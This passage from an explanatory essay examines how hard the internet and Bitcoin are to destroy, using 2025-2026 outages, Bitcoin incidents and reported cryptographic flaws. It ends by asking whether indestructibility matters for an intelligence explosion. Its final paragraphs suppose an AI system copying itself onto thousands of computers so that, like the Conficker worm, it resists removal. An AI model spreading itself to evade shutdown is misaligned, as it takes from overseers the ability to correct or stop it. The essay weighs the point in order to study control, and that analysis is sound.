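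Doyle and colleagues also built two small model networks, one with central hubs and the other laid out like Abilene. Each node in one network had a counterpart in the other with the same number of links, yet the Abilene-like network could carry more than 100 times as much traffic. Counting each node's links is therefore not enough to tell whether a network has a weak point in the middle.

Earlier researchers had reported a different arrangement, with hubs among the routers. *Mathematics and the Internet* (Willinger, Alderson and Doyle, 2009) attributes those hubs to the measuring tool, traceroute, which lists the addresses a message passes through. Some providers hide the inside of their networks, and traceroute then shows each such network, which may span a continent, as one machine with a huge number of connections.

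The map of organisations has different flaws. According to *A critical look at power law modelling of the Internet* (2009), some researchers thought that as many as 35 per cent of its links were missing. Those who believed the hubs were real replied that if the links were actually spread at random, each network would need about 100 on average, whereas the maps showed five to seven. Sceptics answered that this rules out only one alternative. The engineers seem to have the stronger argument about routers and cables, but the exact pattern of links between organisations was still unsettled.

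Willinger and colleagues think the internet's real weakness is that its designers assumed every connected computer could be trusted. The network is very good at sending data around broken equipment, but because of that assumption, an attacker can exploit the same protocols that keep it running. On this view, people can do more harm by giving the network false or hostile instructions than by destroying its parts.

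### Shutdowns, cable cuts and cloud failures

Recent outages mostly fit that view. The company Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites, so it can see when a country's traffic disappears. The table uses two of its reviews, *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (Cloudflare, 2026) and *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026).

| Place and start (2026) | Cause | Traffic lost | Recovery |
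|---|---|---|---|
| Republic of Congo, 2 January | Fault in an undersea cable | 82% | 2.6 days |
| Uganda, 13 January | Government order before an election | Nearly all | Partial after 4 days, full after 13 |
| Iran, 28 February | National shutdown during military strikes | Over 99% | Partial after 88 days |
| Republic of Congo, 15 March | Shutdown on election day, never officially explained | Nearly all | About 60 hours |
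| Cuba, 16 March | Collapse of the electricity grid | 65% | Over 30 hours |
| Saint Lucia, 21 June | Cut in a fibre cable | 60% | About 20 hours |

The longest of these outages, in Iran, was deliberate. The country's networks kept announcing their addresses to the rest of the world throughout, which suggests that the authorities filtered traffic rather than disconnecting equipment. Some approved users could still reach approved sites. When access returned in late May, traffic reached 40 per cent of its earlier level, rose briefly to 90 per cent and then settled near 59 per cent.

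Deliberate shutdowns are also common. Cloudflare counted 49 internet disruptions between July and September 2026. Governments ordered 19 of them, power cuts caused 14 and natural disasters caused five (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloudflare records 49 global internet disruptions in Q3*). One power failure at a facility in Honduras where networks connect cut the country's web traffic by 63 per cent for about three hours.

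The internet as a worldwide system survived all of these events, but most Iranians lost access to it for nearly three months. Someone in Norway would have noticed the events only when trying to reach the places affected.

Failures at a large company can reach much further. On 19 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, began an outage of about 14 and a half hours. Signal stopped working and Slack and Zoom had problems, along with thousands of other sites and apps, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how it happened. Many Amazon services depend on a database called DynamoDB, and computers find it by looking up its address in a directory. Three copies of a program, in separate locations, kept that directory up to date:

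1. One copy fell far behind and was still working from an old list of addresses.
2. A second copy finished installing a new list and began deleting old ones.
3. The first copy then wrote its old list over the new one.
4. The second copy deleted that list as out of date, although it was now in use. The directory entry was empty, and none of the three copies could repair it.

Amazon had run three copies so that the system would survive the loss of any one. The outage came from the way the copies interacted, though none of them had broken down. Engineers restored the directory by hand in under three hours. Most of the remaining delay came from the recovery itself. So many servers tried to register again at once that their requests expired before the system could process them and then rejoined the queue.

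Physical damage took longer to repair. In March 2026 drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged one in Bahrain. At the end of April Amazon said its Emirates region still could not reliably support customers' applications. It had advised customers to back up their data or move to other regions. Extra copies help with this kind of failure, so customers who already had working copies elsewhere were presumably much better off.

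In May 2026 a security measure caused an outage that lasted several hours. DENIC, the registry for .de web addresses, changed the cryptographic keys it uses to sign its directory and began to produce invalid signatures. As Ohlsen describes, directory servers around the world that checked the signatures treated the entries as tampered with and stopped connecting people to any .de site, although the websites themselves were working normally. A mistake at one organisation in Germany affected users on every continent because so many servers correctly followed the same rule.

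### Three tests of Bitcoin

Bitcoin doesn't depend on a central company like Amazon, and its network has run since 2009. Its most important rule, the limit of 21 million bitcoins, came closest to failing on 15 August 2010, when someone used a bug to create about 184 billion.

The software counted money in units of a hundred-millionth of a coin, and the largest total it could store was about 92 billion coins. The false transaction made two payments, each slightly below that limit. Their sum exceeded the limit, so the software recorded it as a small negative number. The transaction therefore passed the check that senders spend no more than they own. Computers across the network ran the same faulty check and accepted it.

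Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, published a corrected version of the software within about five hours. Miners who installed it rejected the block that contained the false coins and built a new chain from the block before it. The software follows whichever valid chain took the most computing work to produce. The new chain overtook the old one within a day, so even computers that had not updated switched to it, and the false coins disappeared.

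Bitcoin's computers kept running throughout the incident, but the network abandoned dozens of blocks of its record. The limit of 21 million coins stayed in place because a few developers and users agreed on what the rule was supposed to be and acted quickly. This conflicts with the idea that Bitcoin is safe because nobody can interfere with it. A similar repair would be harder today because far more users and money are involved.

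In 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, when it had a little under half of the network's computing power. Between May and early July, the network's total computing power fell by about half. In the worst period, blocks took nearly 14 minutes on average instead of ten, until the network made mining 28 per cent easier, the largest such cut in its history. Miners shipped their machines to other countries, and computing power was back at its earlier level by about the end of the year.

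The ban did not remove mining from China for good, either. According to *Bitcoin Under Stress* (Wu and Neumueller, 2026), China still had 14 per cent of the world's mining in 2025, while North America had 36 per cent and Russia 16. The service lost half its computing power and slowed for a few weeks, but it never stopped. That is impressive, but the Chinese government was trying to get rid of an industry that other countries were happy to take. A ban by all the main host countries at once would be a much harder test.

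Wu and Neumueller also studied what would happen if undersea cables failed. They simulated the removal of cables until more than 10 per cent of Bitcoin's nodes, the computers that check transactions, lost their connection. The figures leave out nodes that use Tor, a network that hides where its users are:

| What fails | Share that must fail to cut off 10% of nodes |
|---|---|
| Cables at random | 72–92%, depending on the year |
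| The cables on the most important routes | 20% |
| The companies that host the most nodes | 5% of routing capacity |

The last row refers to firms such as Amazon, Google Cloud and the German company Hetzner, so the network relies on some of the same hosting companies as the rest of the internet. But 64 per cent of the nodes used Tor by 2025, and many of those would probably keep running if the visible ones disappeared. Losing 10 per cent of the nodes would not shut down the network either. In the simulations for 2025, removing 98 per cent of the cables at random cut off only about 46 per cent of the nodes, because links over land remained.

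Real cable faults have done much less damage. Wu and Neumueller checked 68 of them, and 87 per cent changed the number of nodes by less than 5 per cent. In March 2024 an undersea disturbance off Côte d'Ivoire damaged seven or eight cables and disrupted 13 African countries, but the region had only five to seven Bitcoin nodes. The result reflects where the nodes are more than how well the network copes with losing them.

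Counting connected nodes also misses a problem specific to shared records. If the network split in two, miners on both sides would keep adding blocks, creating two versions of who owned what. When the halves reconnected, the software would keep the chain with more computational work behind it and discard the other. People on the discarded side could lose payments they had received days earlier, even though every machine had survived.

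### A weakness in every copy

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the encryption and signature methods that secure internet traffic. The flaws lie in the mathematics, so careful programming would not have avoided them. The companies wrote that the public faced no immediate threat and that the findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods that rely on different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers.

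The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. Bitcoin's signatures use elliptic-curve mathematics, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the statement leaves open whether the weaknesses extend to it. There is therefore no basis for saying whether the discovery affects Bitcoin.

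It is still worth asking what a broken signature scheme would do, because this is the kind of failure that distribution cannot prevent. The owner of a bitcoin spends it by signing a payment with a private key, which is a secret number. Everyone else checks the signature with a matching public key. The scheme works only if nobody can calculate the private key from the public one. If someone could, a theft would go like this:

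1. The thief finds an owner's public key in Bitcoin's record, which anyone can read.
2. The thief calculates the private key and signs a payment to an address of his or her own.
3. Every computer on the network checks the signature, finds it valid and records the payment.

No machine would fail, and thousands of copies of the record would all list the thief as the coins' new owner. This is the shared fault q in the formula above, and adding more computers would not reduce it.

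Some coins would be safer than others. Many Bitcoin addresses show only a hash of the public key until the owner first spends from them, so a thief would have to wait for that moment and then act before the network confirmed the payment. Users could also adopt one of the post-quantum schemes, as Anthropic and OpenAI plan to do for their own systems by mid-2027. But owners would have to move their coins to new keys, which people who have died or lost their old keys can't do. The remaining users would have to either leave those coins to thieves or freeze them, and freezing would break the rule that nobody can take another person's money.

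Trust might fail before any of this happened, since people can sell as soon as they believe a theft is possible. They did not panic on the day of the announcement, when the price of a bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and then fell back, according to The Rupture Brief. But this is poor evidence of how people would react to a real break as long as only a small group knows which algorithms are weak.

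### Surviving damage and stopping a process

Indestructibility is a fairly clear criterion once someone specifies what has to survive and which threats it has to withstand. On the evidence so far, the internet and Bitcoin are very hard to destroy worldwide, but neither is indestructible. Local service fails often, and a shared fault can affect every copy at once.

An intelligence explosion doesn't need an indestructible machine, because each machine needs to last only long enough to produce the next. If a fire destroyed Good's ultraintelligent machine the day after it designed a better successor, the successor could still design the machine after that.

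Many things that are very hard to destroy have never caused an intelligence explosion. Bacteria have survived for more than three billion years, through every mass extinction. The computer worm Conficker infected millions of machines from late 2008, and despite an international effort to remove it, it was still on hundreds of thousands of them a decade later. Its creators released several versions, but the worm itself only made copies and did not improve its own design.

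Indestructibility concerns whether a thing survives damage, which is a separate question from whether people can stop a process. Defenders of the criterion could answer that a process people can halt has not really run away, so "explosion" may be too strong a word for an AI project that laboratory staff can switch off whenever they like. This is a reasonable point about control, and anyone worried about an intelligence explosion should care a great deal about whether people could stop it. But a process can run away even if it soon destroys itself or people could have stopped it. An atomic bomb destroys itself within about a millionth of a second of the start of its chain reaction, and people still consider the reaction a runaway process. A forest fire that people could have put out on the first day is still out of control a week later if nobody did.

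An AI system could also be hard to destroy even if its self-improvement could be stopped. A system that had copied itself onto thousands of computers might be as hard to remove as the Conficker worm. But if training a better successor took a large data centre, and governments closed them all, the copies could survive for decades without producing another generation.
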